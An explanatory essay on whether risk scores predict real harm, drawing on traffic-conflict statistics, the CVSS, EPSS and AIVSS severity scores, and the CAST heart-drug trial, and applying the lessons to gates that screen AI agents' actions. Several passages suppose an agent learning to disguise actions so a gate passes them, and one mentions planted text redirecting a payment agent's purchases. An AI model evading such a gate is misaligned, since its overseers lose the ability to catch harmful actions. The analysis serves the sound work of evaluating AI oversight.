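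One way to check that is to count conflicts and crashes at many junctions and see whether they rise together. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about rare extremes, instead predicts crashes from near misses alone. That leaves the crash records free to test the prediction. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a cut-off, such as 1.5 seconds, and call any shorter time to collision a conflict.
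2. For each conflict, calculate x, the amount by which it falls short of the cut-off. A time to collision of 0.9 seconds gives x = 0.6, and a collision is x = 1.5.
3. Fit a curve to these shortfalls, usually the generalised Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a conflict exceeds x is (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ). Here σ sets the spread and ξ sets how quickly the tail thins out.
4. Read off the chance at x = 1.5 and multiply it by the expected number of conflicts.

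According to *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026), earlier research found that this approach predicts crashes better than one that keeps only the worst conflict from each block of time.

The prediction depends heavily on ξ, which is hard to estimate. The figures below are invented, with σ at 0.4 and 1,000 conflicts a year.

| ξ | Conflicts shorter than 1 second | Predicted collisions a year |
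|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 24 |
| −0.1 | 26% | 9 |
| −0.2 | 24% | 1 |
| −0.3 | 21% | 0 |

The four curves look similar over the range of the data but very different in the range that corresponds to collisions. Under the last curve, a collision is impossible.

In an early test in 2006, Songchitruksa and Tarko used post-encroachment times to predict right-angle collisions at twelve junctions with traffic lights. At seven junctions, the prediction fell within the range implied by the crash records. That is encouraging for a method that used no crash data, but five failures out of twelve is a lot. Songchitruksa and Tarko attributed the large uncertainty in their estimates to short observation periods.

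*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction* uses conflicts from simulated traffic. This makes data plentiful, but it assumes that simulated drivers have the same near misses as real ones, including the closest.

Car makers also use time to collision as a gate. An automatic braking system warns the driver when the time gets short and brakes if it gets shorter still. In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared police-reported crashes for cars with these systems and for the same models without them. Cars that only warned the driver ran into the vehicle in front 27% less often, and cars that also braked did so 50% less often. Buyers chose whether to pay for the system, so more careful drivers may account for part of the difference, although Cicchino adjusted for other influences on crash risk. No gate on AI actions described so far has a comparable count of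 real harm with and without it.

The same time-to-collision score can mean a different crash risk when a computer is driving. Suppose the car 40 metres behind the lorry has a time to collision of 2 seconds and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. A person who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 30 metres before braking and hits the lorry at about 56 kilometres per hour. A computer that reacts in 0.3 seconds stops with 9 metres to spare. A curve fitted to human drivers' near misses could therefore badly overestimate an automated car's crashes. It could also underestimate them if the computer's rare failures come without near misses beforehand.

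### A severity score for software flaws

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a software flaw from 0 to 10. A person judges things like whether an attacker could use the flaw over a network and how much data they could read, and a formula turns these judgments into a score. Organisations then set thresholds on the score. For example, a shop that accepts credit cards is supposed to have no flaws that score above 4.

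In the version of CVSS in use until the mid-2010s, the formula for any flaw with some impact was

score = 1.176 × (0.6 × impact + 0.4 × exploitability − 1.5)

where impact and exploitability each run up to 10. Allodi and Massacci (2013), in *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, found that almost every flaw had an exploitability between 8 and 10. That part of the formula can therefore change the total by less than one point for nearly all flaws, while impact can change it by several. The score mostly shows how much damage an attack could do, and it says very little about whether anyone will attack.

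People also apply the ratings inconsistently, which is the subject of *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023). *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) sorted the scores from CVSS and three other systems into bands and found little or no agreement between the systems. Only a record of attacks can show which of them is wrong, since attackers may ignore a severe flaw.

Allodi and Massacci had such a record, a list of 1,277 flaws that the security company Symantec had seen attackers use. They borrowed the case-control design that linked smoking to lung cancer, and developed it further in *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* (2014). The researcher starts with the cases (here, exploited flaws), finds controls with similar characteristics, and compares how often each group had the suspected risk factor (a medium or high score). They drew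 the comparison flaws at random 400 times from the national database of almost 50,000, matching them to the exploited ones by type of impact. These are the median results:

| | Exploited | No recorded exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or high score (6 or more) | 48 | 912 |
| Low score | 4 | 285 |

A company that fixed every flaw with a medium or high score would have fixed 48 of the 52 exploited flaws, or 92%, but it would also have fixed 77% of all the flaws. A random 77% would have included about 40 of the 52, so using the score would have fixed about eight more exploited flaws than choosing at random.

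Allodi and Massacci put this contribution at 3.5 percentage points, since attackers used 5% of higher-scoring flaws and 1.4% of low-scoring ones. They compare it with seat belts, which cut the risk of death by 43%. This comparison understates the value of CVSS, because the seat-belt figure is a proportion of the original risk, while theirs is a difference in percentage points. As a proportion, a low-scoring flaw was about 72% less likely to be exploited than a higher-scoring one. Their practical complaint is still valid, because 95% of the flaws that the score marked for fixing had no recorded attack.

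Exploit kits, which are ready-made attack software sold on the black market, were a cruder guide but in one respect a much better one, because attackers had used 76% of the flaws included in them. However, the kits covered only about 6% of the flaws on Symantec's list, so a company that fixed only the flaws in kits would have left nearly all the flaws on the list unfixed. Allodi and Massacci also point out that the list is unlikely to include attacks aimed at one particular company.

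### Fitting the score to attacks

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, or EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. Its makers fit it to records of exploitation instead of choosing the weights by judgement. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares EPSS with a rule of fixing every flaw that scores 7 or more on CVSS.

| | CVSS of 7 or more | EPSS |
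|---|---|---|
| Share of all flaws to fix | 50.7% | 6% |
| Share of exploited flaws covered | 74.6% | About the same |
| Share of fixed flaws that attackers used | About 6% | 47% |

These are the maker's own figures, and the company sells support for the system. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, tested the scores independently. They worked out what each score had been 30 days after a flaw's publication, so later information couldn't affect the ranking. They removed flaws that attackers were already known to be using, selected the top 5% by each score, and counted how many the American cybersecurity agency CISA added to its catalogue of exploited flaws over the next 180 days. The last row of the table adds what a random 5% would catch on average.

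| | Published March to December 2025 | Published January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws selected | 1,919 of 38,368 | 758 of 15,141 |
| Later listed as exploited | 40 | 11 |
| Caught by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Caught by CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| Caught by a random choice | 2 | 0.6 |

EPSS was clearly better in the first period. In the second, the numbers are too small to show which score was better. In both periods, more than half of the flaws that CISA later listed were in neither selection.

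CVSS determined less of the selection than the table suggests. In the first period, 3,743 flaws tied at 9.8, and the researchers' tie-breaking rule, which favoured earlier publication, filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places. Depending on how they broke the ties, CVSS could have caught from 3 to 9 of the 40. In the second period, the range was 1 to 5, so a different rule could have reversed the order of the two scores. A deviation score based on a few yes-or-no features will also produce many ties, and an operator who sends the top 5% of actions to a reviewer needs to know how those ties are broken.

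Only 0.8% of the flaws EPSS selected in the first period were later counted as exploited, compared with 47% in the maker's figures. Much of the gap must come from what each test counted. Empirical Security counted any exploitation in the following month, including exploitation of old flaws that attackers had used for years. A rule that selected whatever attackers used last month might do well on that test. Martinuz and Ceravolo counted only new listings in the catalogue, which makes their test harder and closer to a forecast. Their count is also narrower, because it leaves out exploited flaws that never enter the catalogue.

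### The same approach applied to AI agents

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, has extended CVSS to AI agents. Its AI Vulnerability Scoring System, or AIVSS, adds points for ten features of the agent, such as autonomy, access to tools and memory, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1. In version 0.8,

AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × features/10 × threat) × mitigation

where "features" is the sum of the ten ratings. The threat factor is 1 if attackers already use the flaw and 0.97 if somebody has shown that an attack works. The mitigation factor runs from 1, for weak or no protection, down to 0.67.

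*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) used an earlier version, 0.5, to rate 48 threats to a protocol that lets agents make payments. Version 0.5 averaged the CVSS score and the feature sum, then multiplied the result by the same two factors. One threat, in which an attacker plants text that changes what the agent buys, had a CVSS score of 8.3 and a feature sum of 6.5. Version 0.5 gave it 7.2 ("High"), while version 0.8 gives 9.4 ("Critical") with the same inputs. No count of incidents shows which formula is more accurate.

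The mitigation factor has a similar problem. If the operator has strong protections, the formula multiplies a flaw's score by 0.67, so even the maximum of 10 falls to 6.7, or "Medium". OWASP calls the 0.67 a "provisional anchor" based on consensus among the designers, and plans to calibrate it once organisations report how well their protections work. It also rightly warns users not to average scores, because the step from 5 to 6 doesn't represent the same increase in risk as the step from 9 to 10. But the formula itself adds and multiplies ratings that have the same uneven steps.

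*Beyond the Mandate* adds two rules for rating the features. Unpredictable behaviour, for example, counts only if a language model's decision helps the attack succeed. Such rules may make the ratings more consistent, but they aren't evidence that the ratings track harm. There appears to be no published test of whether threats with higher AIVSS scores later cause more incidents, even though OWASP's guide includes a section on using the system to decide which agents to release.

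### Drugs that improved the score and killed patients

Doctors often can't wait years to see whether a treatment saves lives, so they measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. They call this a surrogate endpoint.

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats, in which the heart contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts why these beats became a target for treatment. An extra beat pumps too little blood and can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that is usually fatal without treatment. Patients with more extra beats were also more likely to die. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed the beats, so it seemed obvious that they would save lives.

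The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, began in 1987 to check. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient, and only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed went on to the main comparison. The treatment had therefore improved the score of everyone who entered it. The trial then assigned 1,498 patients at random to one of the two drugs or a placebo. The investigators ended this part of the trial early, after patients had been in it for ten months on average. Their full report, published in 1991, gave these counts:

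| | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other deaths | 20 | 10 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports a 2.5-fold increase in the risk of death from any cause and a 3.6-fold increase in the risk of death from irregular heartbeat. The counts in the table imply 2.4-fold and 2.6-fold. The higher figures match the interim analysis from 1989, when the investigators stopped giving the two drugs. A follow-up trial of a third drug also ended early because more patients died on it.

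Extra beats predicted death because a badly damaged heart produces them and is also more likely to fail. Suppressing the beats with drugs didn't repair the damage, and patients did worse, possibly because the drugs did harm of their own. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, rhythm disturbances and interruptions to the heart's blood supply were about equally common in both groups, but they were more often fatal in patients on the drugs.

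Some philosophers think CAST proves that statistics should outrank reasoning from mechanisms. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses a rival reading, in which drug industry money distorted the evidence and the case doesn't settle which should come first. On either reading, a plausible mechanism and a correlation with death were not enough to show that the drugs would save lives. The argument for a deviation gate usually has a plausible mechanism but so far no correlation with harm.

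### When can a surrogate replace the outcome?

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict answer in 1989, which textbooks usually present as four criteria:

1. The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. The treatment changes the true outcome.
3. The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
4. Once the surrogate is known, the treatment provides no further information about the true outcome.

The fourth condition, P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate), is the hardest to meet. It means that two patients with the same number of extra beats must have the same risk of death whether or not they take the drug. In CAST, patients on the drugs had fewer extra beats and died more often, so the condition can't have held.

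The criterion applies to gates if the gate is the treatment, the score is the surrogate and harm is the outcome. Suppose that, with the gate off, 1 in 1,000 actions scoring below 0.4 does damage. If the agent learns to disguise actions the gate would block, the figure might be 5 in 1,000 with the gate on. The relation between score and harm would then depend on whether the gate was on, and measuring it with the gate off would understate the danger of the actions the gate allowed.

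Prentice's fourth criterion is almost impossible to confirm, because a trial that finds no remaining effect of treatment may just be too small to detect it. In 2000, Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues proposed using many trials. For each one, researchers calculate how much the treatment changed the surrogate and how much it changed the true outcome, then fit a line across the trials:

effect on outcome = a + b × effect on surrogate

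If the points lie close to the line, a treatment's effect on the surrogate in a new trial is a good guide to its effect on the outcome. Each trial supplies only one point, however many patients it has. Ten trials of a thousand patients each give ten thousand data points on whether sicker patients have worse scores, but only ten on whether treatments that improve the score save lives. For gates, each point would be a separate experiment in which researchers switched a gate on at random and counted the harm. The relation also holds only for treatments like those already tested, so it may fail for drugs that lower the score in a new way or for a new kind of gate.

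### What the fields have in common

In all three fields, someone other than the score's designer recorded the outcomes. Police officers recorded the crashes, Symantec and CISA recorded the attacks, and hospitals recorded the deaths. Only the death records are close to complete, but the gaps in all three don't depend on what the score predicted. A gate's own log of blocked actions isn't independent of its score in this way.

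Comparing the results with a trivial rule changes how good most of them look. The CVSS rule covers 74.6% of exploited flaws, but it fixes 50.7% of all flaws, so a random choice of the same size would cover 50.7% of the exploited ones. In CAST, the placebo group provided the comparison. If every patient had taken the drugs, doctors would have seen only that 92% survived and that their extra beats had gone.

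The fields differ most in whether they tested what happens when someone acts on the score. CAST did this by random assignment, and Cicchino came close by comparing cars with and without automatic braking. The security studies didn't test this. Allodi and Massacci call their 3.5 points a "risk reduction", but they compared flaws with one another, not companies that followed different rules for fixing them. None of these studies measured whether companies that use EPSS suffer fewer break-ins. The last of the six claims that a gate must support, that the relation survives use as a gate, is therefore unproven for software scores as well.

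A validated score also needs rechecking when its use changes. Empirical Security reports that the third version of EPSS slowly lost some accuracy over two years, although nobody had altered it. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the fifth version, released in June 2026, scored 0.633, compared with 0.514 for the fourth version on the same data. Guessing would score about 0.025 on this scale, and a perfect ranking would score 1. Findings of harm can also be applied too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticizes doctors for extending CAST's warning to patients with other heart conditions, whom the trial did not include.

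### Where gates on AI are harder to check

The other fields have far more harm to count. CAST recorded 89 deaths in under two years, and Empirical Security collects evidence of about 12,000 exploited flaws every month. Few organisations publish comparable records for AI agents, and measuring rare harm requires large samples even when the system stays the same.

AI systems also change faster. A human heart in 1991 worked much as it had in 1987, so the result was still useful when the trial finished. An agent's provider may replace the underlying model several times in four years. Road engineers face a mild version of this problem when automated cars join the traffic, but they still have years of crash records from the human drivers who share the road.

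Finally, an agent may respond to the score itself, which a heart does not do. Drivers might pay less attention in a car that brakes for them, and attackers could move to flaws with low scores because companies leave those unfixed. Both changes would probably take months or years to show up in the records. But an agent trained against a gate can try to pass it thousands of times before anyone has recorded a case of harm.
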